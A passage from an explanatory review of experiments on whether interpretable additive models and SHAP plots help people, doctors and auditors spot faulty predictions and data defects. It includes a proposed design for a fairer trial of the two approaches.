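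Linearising the additive models lowered AUC by only about 0.003 on public credit data. But the straight line sets every risk below about 7% to 0 and every risk above about 93% to 100%. In the Ontario records, where about 1% of adults died within a year, most people would get a risk of exactly zero. If a lender decides with the logistic model but shows people the linearised one, the explanation is also no longer exact. An auditor can avoid both problems by not linearising the model and instead asking for the predicted probability before and after a change for several typical people.

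### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It therefore added as much for the two extra bathrooms as for 700 square feet, though the whole apartment had only 726. Because a linear model cannot make the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms, the predicted price was far too high.

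Everyone who had the model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model, and those who could see the coefficients gave estimates closest to the model's mistaken price. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth gave the same result.

Two changes removed this disadvantage. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people resist the model's price whether or not they could see its coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Even with these changes, people who saw the coefficients were no better at catching mistakes than people who did not.

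The readable model helped the researchers themselves design apartments that it would misprice, because they could see how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Auditors are more like the researchers, since they look for faults in the model as a whole, while a loan officer or doctor who checks one prediction at a time is more like the participants.

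### Finding faults in the data and the curves

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a study that was closer to an audit. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on census data with known faults to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a GAM and its plots, and five used SHAP plots of a black-box model with almost the same accuracy. All of them answered questions about the inputs with faults.

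| Fault in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Together, the participants noticed a fault on 11 of 44 occasions, or 25%. This was low, given that the questions pointed them to the right inputs and Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The filled-in ages produced a spike at 38, much like the drop in the PFratio curve. One GAM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

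The participants did better on two questions that depended less on reading plots. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model.

These counts combine both tools, and the groups were too small for a comparison, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, again showing each person either GAM or SHAP plots. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. One possible reason is that the points in SHAP plots of a black box are scattered. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a doctor who sees one SHAP value for age may wrongly assume that similar patients of about the same age have similar values.

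Some survey participants saw false plots, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and among them GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. This is the best evidence from these experiments that GAM plots help people notice something wrong. But few participants in any group wrote down a suspicion, and about two thirds of all of them rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. Neither result differed between the tools.

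Only 1.9% of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant on a GAM curve or the equivalent SHAP plot. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The study modestly favours GAMs, but it compared two software packages as well as two approaches, and Harsha Nori, a co-author, had helped build the GAM package.

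Doctors can learn to read the plots quickly. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed a ten-minute video to 12 doctors at the German hospital whose readmission model the same group later reviewed. The doctors then examined eight terms from a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, four shown as single-input curves and four as heat maps. The researchers had also chosen the terms so that half followed medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

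The doctors read values correctly 91% of the time and correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the terms. Guessing would get 50% of the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew the answer for about two thirds of them. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain". They did about as well on heat maps as on single curves, although several complained that the heat maps showed only weak effects.

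Deciding which terms to keep was much harder. The doctors' agreement scored 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score would have been 1 if every doctor had kept the four sound terms and rejected the others, so they probably did not reject the contradictory terms much more often than the sound ones. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards, with some willing to include doubtful curves and treat the output with caution. An auditor should therefore agree with reviewers on criteria for removing a term before the reviewers see any plots.

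### Making better decisions

Understanding a model may not help people make better decisions with it. When estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, people who saw the full workings of a simple two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. Participants with a model made more accurate estimates than those without one, but on average their estimates were less accurate than the model's.

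*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found that none of eight versions of SHAP made people's decisions more accurate, though explanations consistently made them more confident. The versions differed in how they filled in missing inputs. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, seeing a model's risk score either alone or with one of the SHAP explanations. Standard measures of faithfulness and simplicity did not predict which explanations people found clear, so a good score on them does not guarantee that an explanation will help an analyst. The experiment did not include a GAM's own curves, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

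Explanations can also appear to help when they only make people more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI were right in 80% of cases, explanations would raise the share of appropriate responses from 64% to 67%, even though people had become no better at telling good advice from bad. Studies should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

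Clinicians seem to respond similarly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation changes how much clinicians rely on AI advice, but does not necessarily help them recognise bad advice. In one set of dermatology experiments the paper describes, explanations made laypeople more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In a student thesis by Orlowska, clinicians who received SHAP or decision-tree explanations for COVID-19 patients followed the AI 86% of the time, though only half of its classifications were correct. This suggests over-trust, but does not show that the explanations caused it.

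Many medical studies measure only whether clinicians like an explanation. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave SHAP's overview plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME 3.1. In a study described in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), 63 surgeons and physicians trusted clinician-friendly explanations more than raw SHAP plots. Such ratings can help a designer, but they don't show whether people trust the model less when it is wrong, which an auditor needs to know.

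Giving people the plots they prefer may not improve their work either. Rosenberger and colleagues matched models of bike rentals to the preferences of 53 people, who received 44 different versions. The insights these people wrote scored 1.82 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.88 for people who received a version at random. The people with matched models also found them no easier to use. Most insights only described the plots, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Reviewers using different versions in an audit would also find it harder to compare their findings.

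### Language models as readers of curves

A language model could read some of a GAM's curves for the auditor. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted each curve of a GAM into text listing its intervals and heights. They gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, asked it to describe the overall pattern and then asked more specific questions. The text for the whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but any single curve fitted easily.

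GPT-4 read a curve's height correctly in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of the 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but it wrongly put 9 of the other 50 in the same group, though most of those 9 were very close to qualifying. That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023 and is far behind current models, so its error rates don't show how well current models would do. Ordinary software can find the largest jump exactly, so a language model is more useful if it can recognise that a curve makes no medical or financial sense.

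GPT-4 had some success at finding errors with these explanations. When researchers asked it for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve, it pointed out that risk fell above a level of about 5. It suggested that there might be too few patients in this range or that the sickest patients received more aggressive care. A clinician considered the answer accurate and potentially useful. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 to look for something odd, and they did not measure how often it would raise false alarms about sound curves.

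Bordt and colleagues also altered some models to check whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or repeating prior knowledge. After they swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, it reported the reversed effect and called it counterintuitive. They then turned every curve in a model of iris species upside down. Like many of the human participants, GPT-4 described the curves correctly but did not object to them. In the published part of its answer, it recommended only further validation, although it had earlier said that the species has short, narrow petals and the altered model associated the species with long, wide ones.

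A newer language model would probably catch the reversed petals, but it could not account for a hospital's 2019 change to its blood-clotting test unless someone supplied that information. An auditor could use a language model to make a first list of suspicious curves, then take the list to people who know how the hospital or bank produced its data. For a black box, the auditor could give the language model SHAP plots instead, but any distortion in the plots would carry over into its answers.

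### How much applies to professional audits

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, doctors or data scientists, and none of the experiments reproduced a full audit. Kaur and colleagues' survey took about 44 minutes, and the later German review took four hours. Professional auditors would have more time and could check a suspicion against the original records. But the experiments often pointed people to the right input, while an auditor may have to search through hundreds.

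Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested only linear models with at most eight inputs, so their results do not show how people would use a GAM's curves. Of these experiments, only Kaur and colleagues' compared a GAM with SHAP on data with known faults, and just 11 people searched for the faults. It is reasonable to conclude that GAM plots are easier to read, but not that auditors who use them find more faults.

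Some of the results are still useful in practice. Reviewers could write down the shape they expect for each important curve before they see it, as participants in the third apartment experiment did with prices. Software could mark ranges with few cases or many filled-in values, like the warning in the fourth experiment. Reviewers could also judge the curves separately before discussing them, which would help reveal disagreements like those among the German doctors.

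### A fair trial of the two approaches

A better trial would recruit people who review models for a living, such as bank validators or hospital safety staff, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would examine a GAM with its curves and any heat maps, the second would examine a black box with SHAP and partial dependence plots, and the third would examine the same black box without explanations. Both models would be trained on the same records and have similar accuracy. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the plots add anything to direct testing.

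The researchers would plant defects in the training data, including some that an additive model might hide:

| Planted defect | Where an auditor might notice it |
|---|---|
| Treatment makes a dangerous illness look safe | The effect of the illness has the wrong sign |
| Missing values replaced by the average | Risk jumps at one value |
| An input recorded after the outcome | The list of inputs, or a suspiciously strong effect |
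| Two drugs that are dangerous only together | A heat map if the GAM includes the pair, or scattered SHAP values |
| Two nearly identical inputs | Effects that change when someone refits the model |

Before the trial, the researchers would run both models on altered records to check which defects each had learned. If a plain GAM could not represent the drug interaction, for example, its curves would contain no pattern for auditors to find, but the model would still be unsafe for patients on both drugs. The researchers should therefore count this as a missed fault rather than exclude it.

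Both groups would need the same training and equal time, perhaps four hours. They would also need equal access to the data, the list of inputs and the model itself, so that anyone could change a record and see the new prediction, which is one of the black-box group's best methods. Auditors should not know how many defects there are, and some should receive a model with none, because an auditor who reported every curve as suspicious would find every defect.

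The trial would have to be much larger than Kaur and colleagues' first study. Suppose auditors find 40% of the defects with one approach and 60% with the other, and each auditor searches for six. If the searches were independent, about 16 auditors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But someone who finds one defect is more likely to find another. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, each group would need about 32.

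The researchers would mainly measure how many real defects the auditors found and how many false alarms they raised. They should also ask auditors to predict the model's output for several new cases and to decide whether it is safe to use, since an auditor who does well at one of these tasks may do poorly at another. Each group would then try to correct its model, with a developer's help if necessary. The researchers could test the corrected models on records without the planted defects to see whether finding a fault had led to safer predictions.
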